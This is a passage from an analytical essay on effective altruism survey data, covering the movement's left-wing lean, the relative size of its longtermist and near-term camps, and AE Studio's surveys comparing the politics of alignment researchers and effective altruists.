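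People understand political labels differently even within one country. When YouGov asked Americans whether "liberal" means someone on the left, 41% said always, 35% said sometimes and 19% weren't sure. An effective altruist who calls themselves a liberal could mean that they vote for the left, that they believe in free trade, or both.

### Why there are so few conservatives

The most popular explanation for why effective altruists lean left is that they are young and well educated, and that such people lean left. The first part is true: the median survey respondent in 2024 was 31, and 94% of respondents in 2019 had a degree or were studying for one.

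Moss tested this explanation against American polls in the comments on *EA Survey 2022*. About 34% of Americans aged 18 to 29 call themselves liberal and 23% conservative, a ratio of three to two. Among Americans with postgraduate degrees, the figures are 36% and 27%, or four to three. Among American effective altruists, left-leaning people outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 37 to one.

YouGov's figures support the theory even less. In the 30-to-44 age group, which includes the median effective altruist, slightly more people are on the right (33%) than on the left (27%). American men also lean right, by 40% to 24%, and men made up 69% of the EA Survey's respondents in 2024. Based on sex alone, the movement would be expected to have a larger share of conservatives than the public does.

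Attending an elite university might explain effective altruists' left-wing lean better than having a degree does. Moss doubted this because a large share of respondents hadn't attended a particularly prestigious university. In the 2022 results, 61% had not attended a university in the global top 250. In the 2024 results, by contrast, nearly 80% of those who named a university had attended one in the top 200, and about 30% had attended one in the top 25. The two reports evidently counted in different ways, so this explanation remains open. For it to hold, graduates of top universities would still have to be far more left-wing than postgraduates as a whole.

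Conservatives may also be less likely to hear about effective altruism. Rethink Priorities found that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of it. This explanation has better evidence than most of the others, but a two-to-one gap in awareness can't by itself produce a 37-to-one gap in membership.

If age, education and awareness had independent effects, multiplying the three ratios would give about four left-leaning members for each right-leaning one. The true combined effect is probably smaller, because educated people are more likely to hear about effective altruism, so the calculation counts their education twice. Something else must account for most of the gap.

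Religion is a plausible reason why so few effective altruists are conservative. In 2022 about 80% of survey respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and many religious conservatives already give through their churches or through Christian charities such as World Vision. One commenter suggested starting a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation to win American evangelicals' support for bednets, with Bible verses in its promotional materials and on tags sewn into the nets. Another thought that getting Christian conservatives to give more effectively would take a separate movement, built for, and probably by, people who put community first.

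It would be useful to know whether non-religious conservatives are also scarce in the movement, because religion couldn't explain that shortage. The 2022 report gives politics and religion separately, so it doesn't show whether they are.

Another theory is that conservatives care most about family, community and nation, and so have little interest in strangers abroad and even less in animals. This probably puts some of them off global health and animal welfare. The theory works less well for AI safety. As a commenter pointed out, an AI catastrophe would kill your own family and fellow citizens along with everyone else, and religious conservatives may well be more suspicious of AI and technology companies than average.

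A related suggestion is that conservatives are less drawn to consequentialist theories such as utilitarianism, which judge actions by their results. Among effective altruists surveyed in 2019, 81% identified with consequentialism. But people may learn to prefer such theories after joining the movement.

Finally, conservatives may feel unwelcome. A centre-right libertarian in the discussion said that if the same imbalance had involved race or sex, many people would have suspected discrimination and tried to fix it. This commenter could easily imagine a history in which conservative libertarians tired of wasteful government programmes founded effective altruism and it skewed right.

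A group that starts out mostly left-wing can stay that way without any hostility, because most people like to be somewhere with at least a few others like themselves. This would help explain why the percentages have changed so little since 2017. It is hard to distinguish from the other theories, though, since a group that appeals mainly to the left for any lasting reason will also have stable percentages.

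There is little direct evidence that conservatives feel unwelcome. It consists of the eight extra people missing from the 2024 survey, the reader who abandoned the 2017 survey, and some speculation that right-leaning members keep their opinions to themselves at social events. One commenter recalled that the Centre for Effective Altruism had once asked for suggestions about the imbalance, but said they never heard anything more.

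Moss suggested that researchers describe effective altruism to conservatives in several ways and see whether their interest changes. They could also show people an account of a conference attended only by liberals, or of one that included conservatives, and ask how much they would like to get involved. If interest rose sharply with a few changes to the wording or the attendees, that would count against the idea that conservatives reject the movement's principles.

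### Does it matter?

A political imbalance could be harmless. The number of children who die of malaria and the results of a vitamin A trial don't depend on the politics of the people studying them. If conservatives mostly stay away because they disagree with impartiality, recruiting more of them might also weaken the principle that unites the movement.

The worry is about questions that the evidence doesn't settle, where people rely on their political instincts. In the centre-right libertarian's examples, conservatives might put more faith in economic growth, property rights and local businesses as ways out of poverty, and less in handing out money. On AI and nuclear weapons, they might take rivalry between countries more seriously and expect less from regulation or the United Nations. A group with hardly any conservatives may not hear these arguments from people who believe them.

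The August 2025 essay suggests a partial answer. If effective altruists already like markets and free trade, they will come across many of the economic arguments without help from the right. This answer is weaker for international relations, because reading economics doesn't show whether China would keep to an AI treaty. The risk of a shared blind spot is therefore probably greatest in policy work and smallest where GiveWell can consult trial results.

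That argument is about what could go wrong. No survey has measured whether the imbalance has changed any of the movement's decisions, and measuring this would be hard because nobody can observe what a more conservative movement would have funded.

Conservatives govern about half the time in many countries, so effective altruists who want to pass a law or protect an aid budget will often need their votes. One commenter who identified as a centrist thought that a left-wing reputation could make those votes harder to win in the United States. Another noted that conservative governments can be persuaded to adopt policies that help foreigners, animals or future generations, so effective altruists could benefit from knowing how to talk to them.

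Fixing the imbalance might also have drawbacks. Recruiting older people would probably bring in more conservatives, but it could take time and money away from finding talented students. Moss thought that whether the disparity calls for action depends partly on its cause, but accepted that it might harm the movement's thinking whatever the cause. Telling conservatives about effective altruism is easy if they have never heard of it, but better publicity won't help much if they already know about it and think that charity should begin at home.

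## How large each camp is and who belongs to it

The relative size of the two camps depends on which EA Survey question is used to measure it. Respondents asked to divide up the movement's resources give well over half to global health and animal welfare combined. But the long-term camp is larger when respondents are grouped by the causes they rate highest, although a large minority belong to both camps or to neither.

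### How people rate each cause

In 2024, about 1,850 people rated causes on a five-point scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Ballan reports that about 70% rated AI risk at or near the top, and about 70% rated global health and poverty that highly. Biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks) came next.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
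| AI risk | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Respondents could give several causes the same rating, so these figures don't show how many people belong to each camp. If 70% of people favour one cause and 70% favour another, at least 40% must favour both. A large share of the movement therefore thinks AI safety and global health both belong at or near the top.

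Opinion was more divided on animal welfare. It received more top-priority ratings than biosecurity, but about 45% of respondents gave it one of the three lower ratings. Climate change also split respondents, with 35% putting it at or near the top and 38% wanting little or nothing spent on it.

Global health was clearly the highest-rated cause in 2015, when the EA Survey first used a rating scale. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that its average rating had fallen steadily since then, while the ratings of AI risk and animal welfare had risen. These were also the only two causes whose ratings rose between 2022 and 2024. By 2024, AI risk was rated as highly as global health, and animal welfare was among the highest-rated causes for the first time.

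Ballan puts the peak for most other causes at around 2020. That doesn't quite fit the earlier results from Elsey and Moss, who found that biosecurity and nuclear security rose sharply between 2020 and 2022. They suggested COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine as possible reasons.

Part of the long-run trend could come from a change in who answers the survey. The share of respondents who described themselves as highly engaged grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, and highly engaged respondents tend to favour AI safety. But over roughly the same period, AI risk gained support among both more and less engaged respondents, so the changing mix can't explain the whole trend.

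### Dividing up the resources

Because a rating scale lets people rate every cause as important, the 2024 survey also included a question about what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each of four categories: longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), near-term causes that help humans, near-term causes that help animals, and anything else.

| Category | Everyone | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
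|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 35.0% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term, human | 36.6% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Near-term, animal | 24.3% | 26.1% | About 22% |

(The last figure for animals is an estimate worked out from the other numbers in the table.)

The remaining category, "other", averaged 10.0%, which brings the total for everyone to 105.9%. The total exceeds 100% because the survey team averaged each category over only the people who filled it in. Someone who split everything between the first three categories and left "other" blank was not counted as a zero for "other", which raised that category's average.

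If blanks under "other" account for the whole excess, its true average is about 4% and the other three figures are correct. If the excess is spread evenly, the averages fall to about 33% for longtermist causes, 35% and 23% for the two near-term categories, and 9% for "other". Either way, the near-term categories together get 58% to 61% of the resources, and longtermist causes get about a third.

Even highly engaged respondents give more to near-term causes, including animal welfare, than to longtermist ones (55.7% against 38.9%). They give more to longtermist causes than to near-term work for humans, but they also give a larger share to animals than less engaged respondents do.

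The smaller survey, which about 600 people answered in the winter of 2023–24, divided the causes more finely. Elsey and Moss report average shares of 29.7% for global health, 23.2% for AI risk, 16.0% for other existential risks, 18.7% for farm animals and 5.1% for wild animals, with 7.3% left over. AI and other existential risks together got 39.2%, and global health and animals got 53.5%.

Respondents wanted global health to get a smaller share of the movement's spending than it was estimated to receive in 2019, and AI safety and farm animals to get larger shares.

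### How far the camps overlap

Elsey and Moss counted how many respondents to the 2022 survey gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause, a near-term human cause, both or neither, rather than averaging the ratings.

| Highest rating went to | Everyone | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes only | 38% | 47% | 26% |
| Near-term human causes only | 21% | 13% | 31% |
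| Both or neither | 42% | 40% | 43% |

Among all respondents, 26% gave their highest rating to both a near-term human cause and a longtermist one, and 16% gave it to neither. The "neither" group includes people whose favourite was animal welfare, climate change or building the movement. Engagement made little difference to the combined size of these two groups, but a large difference to which side everyone else favoured. Among the less engaged, slightly more people favoured only near-term human causes than only longtermist ones. Among the highly engaged, people who favoured only longtermist causes outnumbered those who favoured only near-term human causes by more than three to one.

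This method probably overstates the size of the longtermist camp. It counts five causes as longtermist and three as near-term, so a longtermist cause has more chances to receive someone's highest rating. A person who rated AI risk and animal welfare equally highly also counts as "longtermist only", because animal welfare isn't on the near-term list.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, global poverty was the most popular top priority when respondents rated specific causes. But when they had to pick one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than chose any other area. Not all of them were thinking of AI, since 46% of the respondents who had called climate change a top priority chose the long-term future.

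### Where animal welfare belongs

Animal welfare usually counts as a near-term cause because its campaigns help animals that are alive now or soon will be. Effective altruists' answers only partly support grouping it with global health.

Rethink Priorities used factor analysis on the 2020 survey to find sets of causes that the same people tend to rate high or low. The three sets it found were longtermist causes, near-term causes and "meta" work such as building the movement. Animal welfare was only very weakly linked to its set. Rethink Priorities has also found that ratings of animal welfare are about as closely associated with ratings of biosecurity as with ratings of global poverty.

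Supporters of animal welfare resemble the long-term camp in some ways and supporters of global health in others. Highly engaged people rate animal welfare and AI risk higher than others do, and global health lower. In 2022, men rated both animal welfare and global health lower than other respondents did.

The two near-term causes also compete for the same people. In 2019, after adjusting for other characteristics, vegetarians and vegans were 32 percentage points more likely than others to choose animal welfare as their single top area, and 17 points less likely to choose global poverty. But the two causes share at least one source of recruits. People who came to the movement through The Life You Can Save, which recommends poverty charities, had roughly twice the odds of others of giving global poverty a higher rating, and likewise for animal welfare.

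The division into two camps therefore describes where the money goes fairly well, but describes people rather poorly. If animal welfare is counted separately, the near-term camp loses its majority in the 2024 resource question, leaving three groups of causes with about 37%, 35% and 24%. Comparing the camps' politics also requires looking at animal advocates separately, since they may have little in common with people who give to malaria charities.

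### Gender, age and student status

The camps differ slightly in who belongs to them. In 2024, women and non-binary respondents rated global poverty, mental health and climate change somewhat higher than men did. Men gave slightly more of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, and students gave slightly less to near-term human causes.

The 2020 results suggest that the gender gap has more to do with near-term causes than with AI. Among more engaged respondents, men and others gave longtermist causes similar ratings, but respondents who weren't men rated near-term causes higher than men did at every level of engagement.

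Elsey and Moss found that in 2022 older respondents gave higher ratings to near-term causes and lower ratings to longtermist ones, even after adjusting for gender, engagement and other characteristics. In 2024, however, age had no substantial relationship with how people divided the resources. That year the team also stopped comparing Americans with everyone else because it found that a few countries with unusual answers, such as India and the Philippines, were driving the apparent differences.

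These differences are much smaller than those linked to engagement, which was by far the strongest predictor of people's priorities in 2024. Even so, no combination of characteristics predicts an individual's choice very well. The models in the 2019 report, which included engagement, gender and membership of various groups, explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in answers.

### Why the most engaged favour AI safety

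Respondents rate their own engagement from one to five, and levels four and five count as high. The survey describes level four as engaging extensively with the movement's ideas, for example by attending a conference or organising a meetup. Level five means heavy involvement, such as leading a local group or working for an organisation aligned with effective altruism.

Todd (2020), in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, reported that 48% of the roughly 450 people who chose level five in 2019 named a longtermist cause as their top priority, 24% a near-term cause and 28% meta work. After allowing for people who skipped the survey, Todd estimated that about 1,000 people in the movement were this heavily involved. That would have made about 480 committed longtermists and 240 committed supporters of near-term causes. At level three, the two most popular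 causes were global poverty, at 30%, and climate change, at almost 20%.

The EA Survey has repeatedly found a link between engagement and support for AI safety. This could be because the movement persuades people, because those who disagree gradually leave, or because AI safety offers more ways to become heavily involved. But in a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, actively involved people considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk.

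#### People who changed their minds

The clearest evidence for persuasion comes from people who took the EA survey more than once. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Between the two, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and only seven lowered it from that level. Nine raised global poverty to that level and 17 lowered it. There was also a net shift towards animal welfare, so people weren't simply abandoning near-term causes.

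These changes occurred within the same individuals, so they can't result from some people leaving and others joining. However, people who disliked the growing interest in AI may have been less likely to take the survey twice, and the sample of 184 is small.

In the 2019 survey, 42% of 1,944 respondents said they had prioritised a different cause when they first got involved. Of those who had changed, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. A little over half now chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area.

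Respondents who changed cause moved mostly toward the long-term future. Among people who chose global poverty as their broad area, 84% had never changed cause, whereas 55% of those who chose the long-term future had switched from another cause. About 22% of all respondents had switched to the long-term future, and about 18% had favoured it from the start. Highly engaged people were also more likely to have switched, which fits the idea that time in the movement changes people's minds.

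People sometimes change cause without being convinced by an argument. One commenter on Todd's analysis said they might look like a convert to longtermism, but were agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of their own. The same commenter suspected that some people felt they had to seem longtermist to keep their access to the community. Another commenter had been longtermist since about 2009 but for years hadn't known how to act on it, and so might also look like a convert.

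#### People who left

Surveys of current members are bad at detecting departures. Rethink Priorities warned in its 2020 report that changes in average ratings might reflect near-term supporters dropping out and longtermists joining, without anyone changing their mind. One commenter on Todd's post thought most of the change came from people leaving, while another personally knew far more people who had changed their minds than people who had left.

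In the 2019 survey, 18% of respondents said their interest in effective altruism had fallen over the past year. Among those who explained why, about 12% mentioned a mismatch between their preferred causes and the movement's, while 18% said they had become too busy.

Departures alone could explain the pattern only if people in some camps were far more likely to leave than people in others. If everyone started with the views of the less engaged respondents in 2022 and nobody changed their mind, matching the views of the highly engaged would require people who favoured only near-term human causes to be less than a quarter as likely to become and remain highly engaged as people who favoured only longtermist ones.

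In 2024, people who gave a high priority to AI risk and people who gave a high priority to global health were about equally likely to expect to still be involved in three years. Supporters of climate change work were somewhat less likely to expect this. But these answers exclude people who had already left, and Moss has acknowledged that many supporters of near-term causes may have dropped out before 2017. It is therefore plausible that higher departure rates among supporters of some causes are part of the explanation, but how large a part is unknown.

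#### People who found jobs

The definition of engagement may favour AI safety. Someone who leaves a career in finance to work at an AI safety organisation will probably count as level five, while an equally committed person who runs a vaccination programme for a government may not, because their employer has nothing to do with effective altruism. As one commenter observed, people in global health can easily find work outside the movement, where the survey is less likely to count them.

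The supply of jobs has moved in the same direction as members' priorities. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that AI-related vacancies on its job board rose during 2023, plateaued in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. Another commenter pointed out that most money for building the movement went to longtermist work, and argued that global health had ranked first despite this disadvantage. Moss replied that extra funding probably brought diminishing returns, and that backing from prominent effective altruists might have mattered more.

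Jobs can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in measures that have little to do with employment. EA Forum members leaned towards longtermist causes in 2019. In the 2022 data, so did people who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge, which is more surprising because anyone with an income can take the pledge and the organization began with a focus on global poverty.

Persuasion is therefore the best-supported explanation, at least if it includes social pressure as well as argument. Jobs probably widen the gap, especially at level five, which is partly defined by working for the movement.

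Their influence may have grown since the last published survey. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that rapid progress in AI had greatly raised the expected impact of working on it compared with these other areas. The board still lists junior roles in these areas and links to specialist boards for more senior ones. Experienced malaria researchers can still find jobs through those links, but they now have one less reason to stay in touch with the movement.

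## Whether the two camps differ politically

Alignment researchers are probably less left-wing than effective altruists, but hardly any more conservative. The most direct evidence comes from two small surveys in spring 2024, and many of the alignment researchers who answered may not consider themselves effective altruists. Larger surveys within the movement give little sign that people who favour AI safety differ politically from people who favour global health, though nobody seems to have published a table that would settle the question.

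### The AE Studio surveys

AE Studio, a company with its own interest in alignment research, ran one survey for alignment researchers and another for effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. Berg (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that the company found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It gave $40 to charity for each respondent who was either an alignment researcher with grant funding or an effective altruist who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

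| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 250 | 124 |
| Progressive | About 80% | About 55% |
| Conservative | 2 people | 4 people |
| Men | 60% | 84% |
| Age | Mostly over 30 | Mostly under 30 |
| Involved for at least two years | About 65% | About 40% |

People who called themselves neither progressive nor conservative account for most of the 25-point gap in progressives. They made up about two-fifths of the alignment researchers and about a fifth of the effective altruists. Many of them wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio grouped together as "other".

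The difference between two conservatives and four is weak evidence that the camps differ politically. If the six conservatives were spread at random across the two samples, at least four would be alignment researchers about one time in ten. Berg was more worried that both groups had so few conservatives, since both were becoming more involved in policy.

The results are also more than two and a half years old, so they don't include anyone who has taken up alignment research since spring 2024.

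### Chance and self-selection

If both samples were random, the 25-point gap in progressive share would have a margin of error of about 10 points (1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 250 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 124) ≈ 0.10). The true gap would then probably lie between 15 and 35 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

But the samples weren't random, and the margin of error doesn't account for who chose to respond. Even if 70% of both populations were progressive, differences in response rates could have produced AE Studio's results. Progressive alignment researchers would have to be about half as likely to respond as other alignment researchers, and progressive effective altruists about 1.7 times as likely as other effective altruists. Differences of that size are quite possible in a survey that spreads through forum posts. By contrast, response rates would have to differ elevenfold to explain away the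 shortage of conservatives in the EA Survey.

The alignment sample may be unrepresentative. One respondent had seen the survey in the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a research programme whose funding was in doubt. This respondent was strongly motivated by the $40 donation and wasn't sure they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. Of the 93 alignment researchers whose donations AE Studio listed, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, more than chose any other organisation. AE Studio replied that only seven of the 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp, and that the camp's public appeal for money might explain why so many chose it.

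The same respondent found that the results depended on who counted as a researcher. In a small sample, about 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio said its main findings generally held up when it filtered the data in different ways, but it didn't publish the political results for experienced researchers separately.

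Another person quit the alignment survey partway through, partly because they doubted that busy researchers would answer a questionnaire from a little-known company. They expected most respondents to be junior, often from small or informal organisations. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

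This shows that AE Studio reached many actual researchers, but the busiest ones could still be missing. About 22 respondents (18%) said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Either leaders were unusually willing to respond or many of these organisations were tiny.

Recruiting through LessWrong may also have lowered the progressive share. *2022 Survey Results*, which covers a survey of LessWrong users with 186 responses, reports that 34% were libertarian and 27% were liberal. In that year's EA Survey, only about 6% of respondents were libertarian. Alignment researchers who never visit LessWrong may have more conventional politics, but AE Studio had little chance of reaching them.

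### Gender and age

The share of men was 24 points higher among alignment researchers, and men lean further right than women in American polls. This could explain only a small part of the 25-point gap. If men in both groups were 20 points less likely than everyone else to call themselves progressive, gender would account for about five points of the gap (24% of 20).

Gender cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every man rejected the label "progressive" and everyone else accepted it, the two samples would differ by only 24 points. Only 40% of the effective altruists would then accept the label, half the share that AE Studio found.

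Comparing the men in one sample with the men in the other would be better, and anyone could do this with the anonymised data that AE Studio released. Comparing the women would be much less useful, because men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers, and that sample included only about a dozen women.

Age probably has the opposite effect. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30, and younger Americans are more likely to call themselves liberal. Adjusting for age might therefore widen the gap a little.

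### Three moral scales

AE Studio also measured respondents' moral foundations, the basic concerns that people draw on when they judge right and wrong. Psychologists identify these concerns by asking people many moral questions and looking for sets of answers that tend to go together. The version that AE Studio used has three scales:

- Traditionalism covers loyalty, respect for authority and the value of a stable community.
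- Compassion covers empathy, fairness and care for vulnerable people, including the idea that people should get help according to need.
- Liberty covers personal freedom, resistance to excessive government control and the right to personal wealth.

Both groups scored low on traditionalism, as expected from samples with almost no conservatives. Both scored high on compassion, but effective altruists scored higher. Most people in both groups scored near the middle on liberty, with alignment researchers leaning slightly high and effective altruists slightly low.

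This fits the answers about politics reasonably well. Someone who values personal freedom and distrusts government, but is not especially attached to tradition, may not feel at home with either progressives or conservatives. The effective altruists' higher compassion score may partly reflect the larger share of women among them, since women tend to score higher on such scales.

Berg describes the differences in compassion and liberty as highly significant, but their size is unclear. The test compares every effective altruist with every alignment researcher and counts the pairs in which the person from a given group scores higher. With 250 people in one group and 124 in the other, there would be 31,000 pairs, and if the groups were identical, each would score higher in about 15,500.

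The published count for liberty is 16,035, which would mean almost no difference between the two groups. Either the test included noticeably fewer than 250 effective altruists or one of the figures is wrong, because otherwise the result could not be as significant as Berg reports. Berg doesn't give the exact numbers for this test, so the published figures can't show how far apart the groups were.

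Although alignment researchers valued liberty, more than 60% of those surveyed supported "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI development. AE Studio cited this result in reply to a reader who had suggested that the researchers' attachment to liberty explained why so few of them backed PauseAI, a campaign group. The reader objected that the survey question combined two proposals, since a person could want AI to slow down without wanting it to stop.

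AE Studio then trained a model to predict each researcher's answer about a pause from their personality and values. The liberty score was the most useful predictor. This supports the idea that valuing liberty is connected to views on a pause, but it doesn't by itself show whether people who valued liberty more were for or against one. The question also didn't specify who would impose the pause. A libertarian might welcome a voluntary agreement between companies but oppose a government order. Berg thought future research should ask about a pause enforced by governments.

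### A cool view of longtermism

The effective altruists in AE Studio's sample were less keen on longtermism than the movement's reputation suggests. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be effective altruism's primary focus, while about 45% disagreed. About 30% thought its shift towards these causes had been positive, and about 35% thought it hadn't.

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict how the rest of the movement would answer. Respondents expected more enthusiasm for longtermism than there was, and thought others would rank AI risk among the most promising causes. Their average prediction for AI risk was 4.43 on a five-point scale, but the actual average rating was 3.84. Berg suggested that respondents had mistaken the priorities of large funders, particularly Open Philanthropy, for those of ordinary members.

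The alignment researchers made mistakes too, wrongly predicting that their colleagues would expect AGI within five years and see safety work as incompatible with making AI more capable. If people misjudge their colleagues this badly on their main subject, they may also misjudge their colleagues' politics, though neither survey asked them to predict those.

However, the effective altruists' predictions may have been more accurate than they look. They were predicting the views of the whole movement, but AE Studio compared their predictions with the answers of about 250 volunteers. If those volunteers were less enthusiastic about AI safety than the movement as a whole, the predictions could still have been right about the movement.

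### The dispute with Rethink Priorities

Moss, who leads the EA Survey, objected to the finding that active effective altruists considered AI risk less promising than global health and animal welfare. In the EA Survey's larger samples, global poverty had been slightly ahead of AI risk overall, with animal welfare well behind. Among the most engaged respondents, AI risk and preventing pandemics ranked highest.

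Berg replied that the EA Survey reached a much broader population, whereas AE Studio had looked for people active in a particular cause. Moss answered with results for two clearly active groups of EA Survey respondents: more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations and about 800 working directly on a cause. Both groups rated AI risk and pandemics highest, so AE Studio's focus on active people couldn't explain the difference.

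Berg also pointed out that the two surveys used different questions. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, so respondents could rate them all highly, while EA Survey respondents said how much priority each should get. Moss accepted that this might matter. He suggested that "promising" could imply a young cause with room to grow, which might favour animal welfare, but he couldn't see how it would favour a cause as old and well funded as global health.

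The two surveys also differed on whether members were lukewarm about longtermism or divided over it. In the EA Survey, many people agreed with a strong statement of longtermism and many disagreed, with fewer in between, which Moss took as a sign of two groups with opposing views. In AE Studio's data, most answers clustered around the middle. Moss thought some respondents might personally favour longtermist causes but not want the movement to have a "primary focus", or might think the movement had handled the shift towards longtermism badly.

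A record of AE Studio's donations helps to explain the conflict. Its list shows where 164 of the effective altruists sent their $40.

| Type of charity chosen | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 81 | 49% |
| Global health, poverty and mental health | 56 | 34% |
| AI, pandemics and other long-term risks | 22 | 13% |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities | 5 | 3% |

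Almost half chose an animal charity. In the 2024 EA Survey, by comparison, highly engaged respondents wanted about 26% of the movement's resources to go to animals and 39% to longtermist causes. People don't always give $40 to the cause they consider most important, and some may have thought it would be more useful to a small animal charity than to a large AI safety fund. Even so, the list suggests that AE Studio reached unusually many animal advocates and rather few longtermists.

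The donation count also weakens Berg's claim that nearly everyone in the sample was highly engaged. If 164 people qualified for a donation, about a third of the 250 respondents either didn't meet AE Studio's standard for being active or didn't choose a charity.

Moss's argument is stronger. Berg didn't accept that the result was wrong, but agreed that the EA Survey's figures were a better guide for decisions because its sample was larger and its questions about resources were more precise.

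This problem makes AE Studio's surveys less representative of the movement but more useful for comparing the camps, because the effective altruists surveyed came mainly from the near-term camp and the alignment researchers belonged to the long-term camp by occupation. But the sample included so many animal advocates that it can't show whether supporters of global health are equally progressive.

The EA Survey also provides a rough check on the political results. It put the left-leaning share of the movement at 77% in 2022 and 70% in 2024, so AE Studio's 80% may be slightly too high. Using the EA Survey's figures would narrow the gap with alignment researchers to 15–22 points. The 55% figure for alignment researchers has no comparable check.

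### Politics and causes in the EA Survey

The EA Survey has asked many respondents about both their politics and their preferred causes, but its published reports contain no table of cause preferences by political view. The closest substitutes are statistical models used to predict which causes people favour.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* mapped answers so that those that tended to come from the same people appeared close together. LessWrong members appeared towards the top, while left-leaning respondents, women and people who had come through The Life You Can Save appeared towards the bottom. LessWrong members were also much keener on AI safety than other respondents, which hints that AI safety supporters might be less left-wing.

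This hint is weak. Ratings of AI risk varied along the map's other, horizontal axis, which runs from less involved to more involved members. The two axes together captured only about 13% of the variation in people's answers. Politics and views on AI could each be linked to LessWrong without being closely linked to each other.

The 2019 results are more informative because the model accounted for politics, gender, engagement and membership of various groups together. Rethink Priorities found that people who weren't on the left or centre-left had 2.8 times lower odds of giving climate change a higher priority (plausible range 2.1 to 3.8). Its report listed the strongest links for each cause, including some with odds ratios as low as 1.9, but mentioned no link between politics and either AI risk or global poverty.

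In AE Studio's data, progressives outnumbered everyone else by four to one among effective altruists and by about 1.2 to one among alignment researchers, an odds ratio of about 3.3. If supporters of AI safety in the EA Survey had differed from other members by as much, politics should have appeared as one of the strongest predictors of support for AI safety.

However, the 2019 model adjusted for LessWrong membership, so it would have hidden part of any political difference that arose because LessWrong members were both less left-wing and more concerned about AI. An unadjusted table might show a moderate gap, but it would still be surprising if the adjustment had completely removed a gap as large as AE Studio's.

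In the latest survey report, *EA Survey 2024*, Pedersen and Moss tested whether respondents' age, gender, ethnicity, student status, engagement and year of joining predicted their priorities. They left politics out of these models, although the survey had asked about it. Rethink Priorities could probably produce the missing table fairly easily from the 2022 or 2024 data.

Such a table should separate men from women, because a political difference between causes might otherwise partly reflect the gender mix of their supporters. In 2018, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women chose AI risk as their top priority, while 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women chose climate change.

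Even then, the table would cover only people who took the EA Survey. None of the published results separates longtermist effective altruists from AI safety workers outside the movement, so researchers can't tell whether AE Studio found a difference between two camps of effective altruists or between effective altruists and people in a related profession.

### Rationalist readers and the general public

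Surveys of readers of Scott Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, could provide some of this missing evidence. The readership overlaps with both effective altruism and AI safety, and the surveys are much larger than AE Studio's. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 responses, and about 5,500 respondents agreed to share their answers publicly.

The Astral Codex Ten (ACX) survey asks readers for their opinions on the existential risk from AI, according to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, which compares them with the American public. Researchers could therefore check whether the readers most worried about AI have different politics, if the public file includes the relevant answers. Alexander removed some political questions from the 2024 file because honest answers might get people into trouble, according to *ACX Survey Results 2024*.

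One reader who analysed an earlier Astral Codex Ten survey found that nearly 70% of respondents were on the left half of the political scale. Those who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than readers overall. LessWrong members may therefore be less left-wing than other effective altruists but still mostly left of centre. None of this shows how readers who work on AI safety compare with those who support global health.

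Longtermism itself doesn't seem to attract one political side more than the other. Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023) compared 183 longtermists with 601 members of the general population. On political ideology, the longtermists averaged 3.21 and the general population 3.17, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Given the sample sizes, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.2 standard deviations. If political views follow a bell curve, AE Studio's gap between 80% and 55% corresponds to about 0.7 standard deviations, which is several times larger.

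Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary*, which covers another sample of the public, also mostly found no clear relationship between longtermist views and left–right position. That sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

The two studies differ on gender. Men in Rethink Priorities' sample rated an explicitly longtermist argument higher than women did, but 63% of the longtermists in the study by Law and colleagues were women or another gender, compared with 47% of the other participants. The shortage of women in alignment research may therefore have more to do with the large male majorities in computing and mathematics than with a gender difference in concern for the distant future.

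The same could be true of politics. If alignment researchers are less progressive than other effective altruists, the most likely reason is that people who go into technical AI work or read LessWrong tend to be less progressive. Researchers could test this by asking machine learning researchers who don't work on safety the same questions AE Studio asked. If about 55% of them also called themselves progressive, the gap would reflect the profession and have little to do with effective altruism.

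## How foreign aid, farm animals and AI safety became party issues

Effective altruists who favour AI safety seem to have much the same politics as those who favour global health, but their causes have different opponents. Much of the difference comes from whether a cause needs government action. A donor can buy mosquito nets without anyone's permission, and few politicians have objected. When supporters of a cause ask for a law or public money, somebody usually stands to lose, and the losers look for allies in a political party.

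The table applies this to the three causes in the United States.

| What supporters want | Who has to act | Who stands to lose | Main political opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
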